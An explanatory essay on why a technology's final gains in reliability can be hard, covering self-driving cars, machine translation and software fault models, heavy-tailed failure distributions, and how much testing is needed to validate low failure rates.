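# Whether the last stretch of a technology's reliability is harder than the first: self-driving cars, virtual reality and AI systems

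## What separates a working demonstration from a dependable product

A technology often works in a demonstration many years before people can depend on it. Self-driving cars are the standard example. How much work remains after a successful public demonstration, and is it harder than the work that came before? The same questions apply to virtual reality headsets and to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

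In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, why the technology had taken so long. Karpathy recalled a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close. More than ten years later, he still would not call self-driving finished, because Waymo had few cars, people still helped them remotely, and most of the public still needed a driving licence. He also mentioned a much earlier demonstration, a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986.

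A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once, usually under conditions its makers chose, but one good run is little evidence that the system is reliable. A car with a 10% chance of failing in each mile will still finish a ten-mile ride without a fault about one time in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a passenger on that ride could not tell it from a car that fails once in a million miles.

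### Counting in nines

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failing for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Engineers often count it in nines, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per thousand uses | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 100,000 |
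| 2 | 99% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 0.001 | 1 |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The lower rows differ substantially, even though their percentages look almost identical. In The Technium's *The March of Nines*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives the example of electricity. At 99.9% reliability, a customer loses about a working day of power each year, and at 99.99%, about an hour.

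A number of nines is also meaningless until we define what counts as one use. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures can appear, such as miles driven, hours worn or tasks attempted. Kelly puts human drivers at about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is eight nines per mile. The same drivers have seven nines per ten-mile trip and four per year of 10,000 miles. Any comparison between "eight nines" for driving and "two nines" for another machine therefore depends on the units used.

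A system is dependable when it is reliable enough for a given use that nobody has to watch it all the time. How reliable it must be depends partly on the fallback, meaning whether it stops, slows down, or hands over to a person when it cannot cope. In Kelly's sketch of this trade-off for cars, every car carries a human minder at 90% reliability. At 99% there is still one minder per car, but in a remote centre, and at 99.9% one minder can look after six cars. Kelly gives no source for these ratios, so they are best taken as an illustration. But a good fallback does turn many would-be crashes into delays, which lets a company open a service sooner, though it must pay people to stand by. Karpathy complains that driverless-car companies still rely on people and have only moved them out of sight.

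### What the next nine costs

People who call the last stretch the hard part may mean quite different things. Karpathy describes a "march of nines", in which each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work as the one before. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. By his rough recollection, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

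Kelly gives the rule that each additional nine of reliability takes equal work, but he also reports some technologists' view that in certain cases each nine takes ten times the time and money of the one before. The claim that many nines remain after the demonstration is much weaker, and it could be true even if each later nine took less time and money than the last.

The difference is large. Take a product that needs eight nines:

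- If all nines cost the same, a 90% demonstration is one eighth of the work.
- If each nine costs twice the one before, the demonstration is 1/255 of the work, and the final nine costs more than all the earlier ones together.
- If each costs ten times the one before, the demonstration is about one part in eleven million, and the final nine takes 90% of all the effort.
- If each costs half the one before, the demonstration is already about half the work, although seven nines are still to come.

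Under Karpathy's rule, each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, so the last is no harder than the first. It only feels harder because the same work removes fewer failures each time. Over a thousand uses, the first nine removes 900 failures, the second removes 90 and the third removes 9, so the effort per failure removed rises tenfold at each step. Some claims that each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before may come from confusing effort per failure with effort per nine.

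The tenfold rule also fits poorly with Karpathy's and Kelly's own accounts. If Tesla gained its two or three nines in five years and each nine takes ten times the work of the last, a team of constant size would need another 45 years for the next one. If each nine took equal work, the team would need about two years per nine, or between 12 and 18 years for the seven that follow a 90% demonstration. Kelly's forecast for Waymo is close to the equal-work rule. He estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion over 16 years, and expects it to need at least another decade and another $25 billion before one person can support 100,000 cars. Under the tenfold rule, the next nine alone would cost about $225 billion.

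This evidence does not establish how much work each extra nine takes. Karpathy is generalising from one project and was unsure of the count, and Kelly attributes the equal-work rule to "workplace folklore" and the tenfold rule to technologists he does not name. Kelly's explanation that doing more of the same rarely delivers the next nine is more useful than either rule. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime takes new layers of redundancy, new monitoring, new working habits and often a different organisation. The amount of work also depends on whether the remaining failures come from a few common faults or a vast number of rare ones.

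In *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a column in the September 1985 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, Bentley printed a "Rule of Credibility" from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs: the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Programmers now know it as the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, its title in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang. The rule is a joke about schedules that overrun by 80%, and it concerns finishing code rather than making finished code reliable.

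### Machine translation, where the argument began

The serious version of the argument dates from 1960, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reviewed the field of machine translation in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. He had visited almost every major American research group in late 1958. In 1952 he was probably the only person spending more than half his working time on the subject. By the end of 1958 it employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 people full time. Their programs turned Russian, German and French into English that an expert could often understand, and many of them thought a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought they had misread this success, because they had solved many problems "but just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

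Bar-Hillel's best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a child's story in which a boy finds his toy box. A reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to have all such facts, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical".

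Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked greater than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence may have tens of thousands of possible English renderings because so many of its words are ambiguous. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four reduces the total to about eighty. The job looks nearly done, but those four words may be exactly the ones that require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel likened this to the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from a 1955 chapter by Bull, Africa and Teichroew. The last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent would remain out of reach regardless of effort. This is more pessimistic than Kelly's tenfold rule, which implies that each additional nine of reliability can be reached with enough effort.

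Some groups had meanwhile lowered their aim to fluent text that was "95%" right, a figure used as a slogan in the field but never measured. Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous because fluent, grammatical output gives the reader few clues that a particular sentence is wrong, and the reader may act on it. He preferred what would now be called a fallback, in which a program that could not select a single translation would print several and leave the choice to a human editor.

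Bar-Hillel's view held up for a generation. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, knew of no estimate that put machine translation's share of the world market above 5%. It was worthwhile only for narrow subjects with restricted language, or for readers who would accept rough text. Macklovitch also quotes Bar-Hillel's bolder 1962 prediction that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

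That prediction has failed. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's main annual comparison, in which professional annotators graded the output. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined earlier rounds of the competition and found that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and machines now meet that standard in many language pairs.

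Machine translation became good without anyone writing the encyclopedia Bar-Hillel thought it would need. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, credit the success of language models largely to training on vast amounts of text, together with a mechanism that weighs each word against the others around it. Bar-Hillel had warned against letting a machine decide by word frequencies alone, but a far richer kind of statistics eventually worked. He was right that the early output was far from good translation, and closing that gap took about six decades. But he mistook the limits of the methods he knew for limits on the task.

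His warning about smooth errors has held up better. The 2025 hospital study *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* asked professional translators to grade translations without knowing who or what had produced them. In Spanish, 7% of sections had errors that could affect a patient's care, for both AI and professional translations. In Somali, the rate was 92% for AI and 13% for professionals. The unit of exposure matters here as well, since nearly a quarter of the AI's Spanish translations had at least one such error when counted by whole instruction sets. Newer models may do better, but an average over popular languages would have hidden the Somali result.

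Automatic scoring can miss such errors too. Kim and colleagues swapped names in reference translations, for instance replacing another painter with Pablo Picasso, and scored the same machine output against the clean and corrupted versions. An older metric still in wide use gave a higher score with the corrupted reference 98% of the time, and the best newer metric did so 23% of the time.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, writing in 2012, credited Bar-Hillel with naming the "first step fallacy", the assumption that early success puts a project on a path that leads all the way to its goal. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. The fallacy concerns whether such a path exists, while people who describe the march of nines take the path for granted and ask only how long it is. In translation, the hand-written rules of the 1950s do look like a dead end, but other methods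 eventually reached the goal.

### What a failure costs in a car and in a headset

Karpathy expects the gap between demonstration and product to be widest where failure does the most harm. Driving is close to the extreme, because a car that misreads a junction can kill someone within seconds, and stopping, its simplest fallback, is dangerous in a fast lane. A self-driving car therefore needs most of its reliability gains before it can carry the public with nobody at the wheel.

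A virtual reality headset that fails usually does much less harm. The wearer may find it uncomfortable or suffer cybersickness, which means nausea, eye strain or disorientation caused by the headset, but can take it off. A company can sell a headset with low reliability and improve it while customers use it, though a buyer who keeps taking it off will eventually stop using it.

One kind of failure also takes much longer to detect than the other. If a headset makes one wearer in ten ill, a trial with thirty volunteers will probably reveal it in an afternoon. But a fleet of cars as safe as the human drivers Kelly describes would average one fatal crash about every 100 million miles.

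## How failure rates fall as faults are found and fixed

The work needed to reach the next nine depends largely on how often each remaining fault causes a failure. A fault is anything that makes a system fail in certain situations, such as a coding error or a car's inability to recognise some kind of road user. Some faults cause a failure every day and others once in a century. Engineers who fix faults after they cause failures will mostly find the frequent ones first.

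### A model of finding and fixing

Suppose a car's software starts with N faults. The car meets fault i at random, on average rᵢ times per mile, and engineers permanently remove the fault the first time it causes a failure. The chance that fault i is still there after T miles is then e^(−rᵢT). A fault that comes up on average once in 10,000 miles has a 37% chance of remaining after 10,000 miles of driving, but about a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining after 100,000.

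Each fault adds rᵢ to the failure rate while it remains and nothing afterwards. The expected number of failures per mile after T miles is therefore the sum over all the faults:

λ(T) = Σ rᵢ · e^(−rᵢT)

If all N faults have the same rate r, the expected failure rate after T miles is N · r · e^(−rT), which falls exponentially. Each additional nine of reliability takes the same extra distance, about 2.3/r miles, but only a tenth as many repairs as the previous nine, because the first nine requires fixing 90% of the faults and the second requires fixing 9%. For a system like this, the last stretch is much easier than the first.

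Engineers rarely know the individual rates, but they can still put a ceiling on the failure rate if they can estimate N. Take a single fault and ask which value of r makes its contribution, r · e^(−rT), as large as possible after T miles. The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT) · e^(−rT), which is zero when r = 1/T. So the worst fault to have left is one that comes up about once in the distance already driven. A more common fault would probably have appeared by now, and a rarer one causes fewer failures. At r = 1/T the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, and N faults can contribute at most N times as much:

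λ(T) ≤ N/(eT)

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived this bound for software and called it surprising because it needs no record of past failures. By their formula, a program with 100 faults that has run for 10,000 hours should average at least 272 hours between failures. With four faults, the minimum rises to about 6,800 hours, so introducing fewer faults when writing the program helps. Both fault counts are realistic for a program of 100,000 lines. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, put good practice at under one fault per thousand lines and reported 0.04 per thousand for a smart-card project of that size.

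The bound is usually pessimistic. A program reaches it only if every fault has a rate of exactly 1/T. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound.

### Heavy tails

Now suppose that faults differ in frequency, and that the number with rates near r is proportional to r^(−1−b), for some b from 0 up to 1. With b = 0, every tenfold band of rates contains the same number of faults, so as many faults occur once every 1,000 to 10,000 miles as once every 10,000 to 100,000 miles. With b = 0.5, each rarer band contains about three times as many faults as the one before.

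Rarer faults each do less harm, so bands should be compared by their total risk. When b = 0, each band carries a tenth of the risk of the next more common band. When b = 0.5, it carries about a third, and as b approaches 1, the two bands carry nearly equal risk. Engineers call the tail heavy when very many individually rare situations together make up a large share of the risk.

With many faults, an integral can replace the sum:

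λ(T) = c ∫ r · r^(−1−b) · e^(−rT) dr = c · Γ(1−b) · T^(−(1−b))

The integral runs over all rates from zero up, c sets the overall number of faults, and Γ(1−b) is a constant for any given b. The failure rate falls as 1/T when b = 0 and as 1/√T when b = 0.5. Adding one more nine of reliability, which means cutting the failure rate tenfold, requires the total mileage to grow by a factor of 10^(1/(1−b)).

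The same formula also gives the number of repairs, since each failure leads to one repair.

| Fault frequencies | Failure rate after T miles | Total miles for one more nine | Repairs for that nine, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Falls exponentially | A fixed extra distance | One tenth |
| b = 0 | Falls as 1/T | 10 times | The same |
| b = 0.25 | Falls as 1/T^0.75 | 22 times | About twice |
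| b = 0.5 | Falls as 1/T^0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| b = 0.75 | Falls as 1/T^0.25 | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |

If each repair takes the same effort, Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work corresponds to b = 0, and the tenfold rule that Kelly heard from technologists corresponds to b = 0.5. The two rules could both be correct, but for different machines.

If the number of faults is finite, the failure rate cannot follow these curves forever. Once T is large enough for even the rarest faults to have had time to appear, the rate falls exponentially, but reaching that point may take more miles than any fleet will ever drive.

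### A billion miles with two kinds of tail

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman imagines a self-driving fleet that meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. There could be 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, or 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The fleet then drives a billion test miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

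If a fleet that fails once per million miles has 100 equally common kinds of fault, it will meet each kind about ten times in a billion miles. The chance that a given kind stays hidden is e^(−10), so if engineers fix each kind when it appears, the expected failure rate drops to about one per 22 billion miles. If there are 100,000 kinds, the fleet meets only about 1% of them over the same distance. The engineers then make about 1,000 repairs, ten times as many as with 100 kinds, but the average distance between failures rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

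A company would struggle to tell early on which situation it was in. After 10 million miles, either fleet would have had about ten surprises, and the failure rate in the easy case would have fallen by only 10%. The difference becomes clear after 100 or 200 million miles. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound does not help much either. With 100,000 faults and a billion miles, it guarantees only a failure rate of at most one per 27,000 miles, far worse than the fleet's actual record.

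Koopman at first left open whether real roads resemble the hard case. His slide on the heavy tail has a question mark in its title, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post from the same year, says only that such a tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. By 2026 he was more pessimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he considers it likely that companies will not solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future.

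Koopman's main reason is that ordinary things combine in so many ways. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. The training data may lack these combinations even though it includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. This makes it plausible that there are many kinds of hazardous situation, though Koopman doesn't estimate how much of the risk they account for.

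### How a growing fleet can gain nines steadily

Progress can be steady even if each nine needs ten times as many miles as the last, provided that mileage grows just as fast. Suppose b = 0 and a company's total mileage grows tenfold every two years. The company gains one nine every two years, and because each nine takes the same number of repairs, its engineering team can stay the same size. Karpathy's account of equal work per nine would then fairly describe the company's engineering work. With b = 0.5, the same company would need four years for each nine, and each nine would take ten times as many repairs as the one before.

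People outside the company might not notice the progress. At b = 0, failures per mile fall as fast as mileage grows, so the fleet has the same number of failures every year. At b = 0.5, the yearly number roughly triples every two years, even though each car is becoming safer. Koopman attributes the recent run of robotaxi incidents to expansion, since more vehicles in more cities encounter more edge cases (situations the system was not prepared for). A growing number of news stories is therefore weak evidence that the cars have stopped improving.

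But the growth has to end at some point. If the company's yearly mileage levelled off, the next nine at b = 0 would take about eight years instead of two, and the one after that about 78. In this model, the last stretch becomes harder because yearly mileage has stopped growing.

### Evidence from hardware

Engineers have measured curves of this kind since the 1960s. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, reported in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964) that quite different machines became more reliable at very similar rates during development. His data covered five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to the *Reliability Growth Models* chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems. When Duane plotted failures per hour of testing against total hours, T, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell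 along a straight line. The average failure rate fell as T^(−α), where α corresponds to 1 − b.

*Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives typical values of α between 0.3 and 0.6. A tenfold improvement takes about 46 times the testing at an α of 0.6, 100 times at 0.5 and more than 2,000 times at 0.3. If α depended only on how often each fault occurs, hardware would have a b of 0.4 to 0.7, which indicates a heavy tail.

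But α also depends on how well engineers fix the faults. The defence manual associates 0.1 with projects that pay little attention to reliability, and 0.6 with a vigorous programme that corrects faults quickly. A shallow curve may therefore reflect slow repairs rather than a large number of rare faults.

Small errors in α also cause large errors in forecasts. In one of the manual's examples, a machine averages 60 hours between failures over its first 100 hours of testing, and its makers want to reach 600. They need 9,000 hours of testing if α is 0.4, but 7,600 if it is 0.41. Real tests seldom determine α that precisely. NIST analyzes a 1,500-hour test with ten failures, three in the first 43 hours and only two in the last 700. The fitted α is 0.52, and the estimated time between failures at the end is 310 hours, with an 80% confidence interval from 158 to 549.

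### Evidence from software

The best-known data on software faults come from Edward Adams of IBM, who in 1984 analysed faults that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Hatton's *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (2001), about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, while a third caused practically none. Each of these rare faults produced an error about once in 5,000 years of running, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Customers could find them within a few years only because so many machines were running the same software.

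Ladkin takes the figure to mean a third of customers' reports, and concludes that testing can expose the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. That seems too pessimistic, because Hatton, like Littlewood and Strigini, takes it to mean a third of the faults, and a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years adds almost nothing to any one machine's failure rate.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, used Adams's tables to work out the shape of the tail. The number of faults with a failure rate near r followed r^(−1.5) among the more frequent faults (b = 0.5) and r^(−1) among the rarer ones (b = 0). If so, each additional nine of reliability required a hundred times as much usage early on but only ten times as much later, and the later nines also required fewer repairs than a constant b of 0.5 would imply. These exponents depend on a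 correction, because Brady and colleagues think Adams misdescribed the quantity in his tables.

They also argue that large systems should follow the 1/T curve. Each failure exposes one fault, which is then fixed, so a failure rate that kept falling more slowly than 1/T would eventually require more faults than the system ever had. This makes 1/T roughly the worst possible long-run performance, a result they call a version of Murphy's law. The argument for a worst case is sound, but their claim that large systems actually reach it is weaker, because if all the faults in a large program caused failures equally often, its failure rate would fall exponentially. Measurements like Adams's support the claim better.

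Other software data point to similar values of b:

- Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, ranked faults in Siemens telephone software from most to least frequent and found that each was rarer than the last by a roughly constant factor. That is b = 0. They cite an earlier NASA study with the same pattern. When they tested their model on five projects, some other model always did better on any given project, but its main rivals went badly wrong on at least one.
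- Littlewood and Strigini tracked a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time grew 11.7-fold, while the average time between failures grew only 3.6-fold. This corresponds to a b of about 0.47, and at that pace the next tenfold gain would take about 80 times the testing.

A log-normal distribution of fault rates, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, could account for both values. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier research suggesting that fault rates follow this distribution, and propose that a program's structure produces it. A fault behind many branches in the code is triggered only when the program takes a particular path at each one, so its rate is a product of many probabilities, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution.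 In this distribution, b is positive among the common faults, zero at the median and negative among the rarest. Studies that covered rarer faults would then find a lower b, as Brady and colleagues did, and the failure rate would eventually fall faster than 1/T.

In their earlier paper, Bishop and Bloomfield also tested a refined version of their bound on the Tropico-R, a Brazilian-designed telephone exchange. Its failure rate fell from about one per day to about one per year, and the refined bound predicted this fall to within a factor of three. The prediction relied partly on hindsight, because they based their estimate of N on the number of faults already found.

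These studies suggest that values of b between 0 and about 0.7 are common for engineered systems. However, none of them involves driving, and a city street may produce a wider variety of situations than a telephone exchange.

### Where the model breaks down

Real repairs sometimes fail. Hatton cites Adams's finding that one in seven corrections was itself faulty. Bishop and Bloomfield show that this matters less than it seems to, because a bad repair replaces one fault with another, and after enough time the same limit applies to the new fault. If engineers need to see each fault fail d times before they can diagnose it, the bound rises d-fold but keeps its shape. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried about safety-critical systems, where a bad repair can do unlimited damage and the only way to become confident in a repair may be to run the system for a long time without a failure.

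Repairs are even less certain in systems that learn from data, because there is often no faulty line of code to correct, and engineers have to add examples and retrain. Koopman says retraining may not work, as with Waymo's difficulties around school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one system learns the whole driving task from data, so engineers cannot easily tell which examples would fix a fault.

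Failure rates can also rise when a system is used in new conditions. The Tropico-R's reliability fell when the operator installed exchanges at new sites, probably because new patterns of use triggered faults that had not shown up before. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) gives the example of a machine that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat. The machine may fail more often in the heat even though it has fewer faults. A self-driving car may likewise fail more often when it moves to a new city.

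If new faults keep arriving, the failure rate cannot stay below the rate of new faults in the long run, because each one causes at least one failure before anyone repairs it. Brady and colleagues derive an equation of this form for living things, in which mutation supplies the new faults. New kinds of scooter or road sign appear at a yearly rate that doesn't depend on how far a fleet drives, so a fleet that drives more miles and shares repairs among its cars has fewer new faults per mile. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes a different limit that hardware can have, in which early failures die away and leave a constant failure rate that further testing does not reduce.

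The model can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that removing one fault leaves all the others in place. A general improvement, such as a better sensor or a better-trained network, may remove thousands at once, including many that nobody has seen. If it removed nine faults in ten, regardless of how common they were, the failure rate would fall tenfold, a gain of one nine. In Koopman's hard case, that would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 10 million, whereas a billion miles of testing and repair added only 1%. This is why engineers following the defence manual start a new line on the graph after a major redesign.

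Machine translation improved through new methods rather than through fixes to individual sentences. For self-driving cars, it matters whether general improvements remove rare faults as readily as common ones. If they mostly help in situations that resemble the training data, rare faults will make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

### Can people fix a long tail one problem at a time?

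The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that fixing each kind of failure after it happens cannot remove the risk from the rarest and largest ones. His *What's Hard About Long Tails?* imagines a fire insurer with monthly revenue of $2.5 million. It faces claims of about $5 million once a year, $25 million once a decade, and so on without limit. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire in future. After a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but Wentworth calculates that its expected loss is still infinite because of the rarest and largest fires. The company has also lost the smaller fires that might have served as a warning.

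The figures in the example do not produce an infinite loss. If the pattern continued, a once-a-century fire would cost about $113 million. Fires of these three sizes would add about $5 million, $2.5 million and $1.1 million to an average year's claims, and the series has a finite sum. The loss would be infinite only if large fires were more common than this. A commenter on the post also objected that no insurer can owe more than the total value of its policies, and Wentworth agreed that in practice the harm from any one event usually has a limit.

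Still, rarer failures may be worse, as in the example, and the fault model leaves this out. Suppose the harm from a failure grows as r^(−s). The expected harm per mile then falls as T^(−(1−b−s)). In the insurer's case s is about two-thirds, and with b = 0 a tenfold cut in expected losses would take a thousand times as long. If b + s reaches 1, expected harm per mile does not fall however long repairs continue, and Wentworth's conclusion is literally true.

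Software can fail this way too. Wentworth's example is Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. On 1 August 2012 somebody accidentally connected the real market to a component that generated random test orders. The company was ruined in the roughly 45 minutes it took to fix the problem.

Wentworth's argument about cars relies on the number of possible faults, not their severity. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause trouble, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. Engineers could spend millions of hours fixing problems one at a time without noticeably reducing the number left. A commenter replied that having many possible failures of this kind doesn't make them likely. Cars at the time failed in simpler ways, for example by classifying a woman holding a bicycle as riding it.

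The commenter is right that the number of kinds of problem does not by itself determine the failure rate. A trillion rare interactions would hardly matter if together they caused one failure in a million. But Wentworth supposes that they account for 30% of problems, so fixing everything else would cut the failure rate by a factor of only 3.3, or about half a nine. They disagree about what share of the risk comes from faults too rare to be seen twice, and neither had data on that.

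Another commenter said that the big technology companies write buggy software, fix problems as they come up, and create enormous value. Wentworth agreed that their software is full of bugs but said it does not need to be highly reliable. If even one bug in a hundred at Google or Facebook killed somebody, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business years ago. He guessed that people who build highly reliable complex software almost never do it by fixing bugs alone. They also write formal specifications, test every part of the code and deliberately try to break it, so they can find faults without waiting for customers to find them.

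The commenter answered that each product has a threshold. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it might win 1% of its potential market, with 0.01% half, and with 0.001% nearly all of it. The numbers are invented, but the idea explains why fixing problems as they appear can be enough for a social network but not for a car. This method reliably brings the first few nines, because common faults are quick to find. A word processor may need little more than that, but a driverless car needs several more nines, and the value of b determines whether repairs alone can deliver them in time.

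## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A company may build a car that almost never fails and still be unable to prove it. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish achieving a low failure rate from validating it, or gaining justified confidence that the rate is low. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime per year, but engineers could confirm this only after many switches had been in use for a long time. A developer who wants permission to run cars without drivers needs the proof before its cars have been used that much.

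Each extra nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold lower failure rate, always takes ten times as many miles of driving to confirm. The miles needed to remove the faults, however, depend on how heavy the tail of rare faults is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a constant probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, the car must drive far enough that this chance falls to 5%:

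(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3. After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

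The 95% means that a car worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that it does not mean the car has a 95% chance of being safe.

A car can also fail this test despite being much safer than human drivers. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. It would have to be a little over four times as safe to have an even chance, and about 13 times as safe to have an 80% chance. A car could still pass after one death, but it would need to drive about 435 million miles in total, or about 578 million after two deaths.

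### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A developer will usually want to show that its cars are safer than human drivers, and the amount of testing this takes depends heavily on how much safer they are. Random variation in a count of deaths is about the square root of the count, so a small difference in death rates is only detectable after many deaths.

Take a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. The gap of 25 is two and a half times the random variation of about 10, which gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's general formula is

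n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and the 0.842 sets the chance of passing at 80%. Because the difference between the rates is squared, an improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles. A large improvement is much easier to show. By an exact calculation, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of proving itself better within 578 million miles.

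Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are more common:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
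| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With RAND's hundred cars, 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones called that calculation "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied that RAND had asked whether test-driving could justify starting mass operation, and 100,000 cars on the road would already be mass operation. Most types of airliner turn out to be safe, but regulators certifying a new type have to judge beforehand whether it is one of the rare ones that will kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

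Jones is right that large fleets collect evidence quickly, and Waymo's driverless mileage has now reached the scale of RAND's smallest figure. But Waymo accumulated those miles by running a public service, which is Strigini's point. Its mileage is also still far short of the billions of miles needed to show a modest reduction in deaths.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier and with a stricter requirement. Critical systems in airliners must commonly have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

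Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years of testing for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies tested at once. At RAND's assumed speed of 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about one death per 3.7 million hours, so showing that a car matches them takes about 2,700 times less testing than showing that the aircraft system meets its requirement.

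Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs, plot how reliability improves, and extend the curve. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

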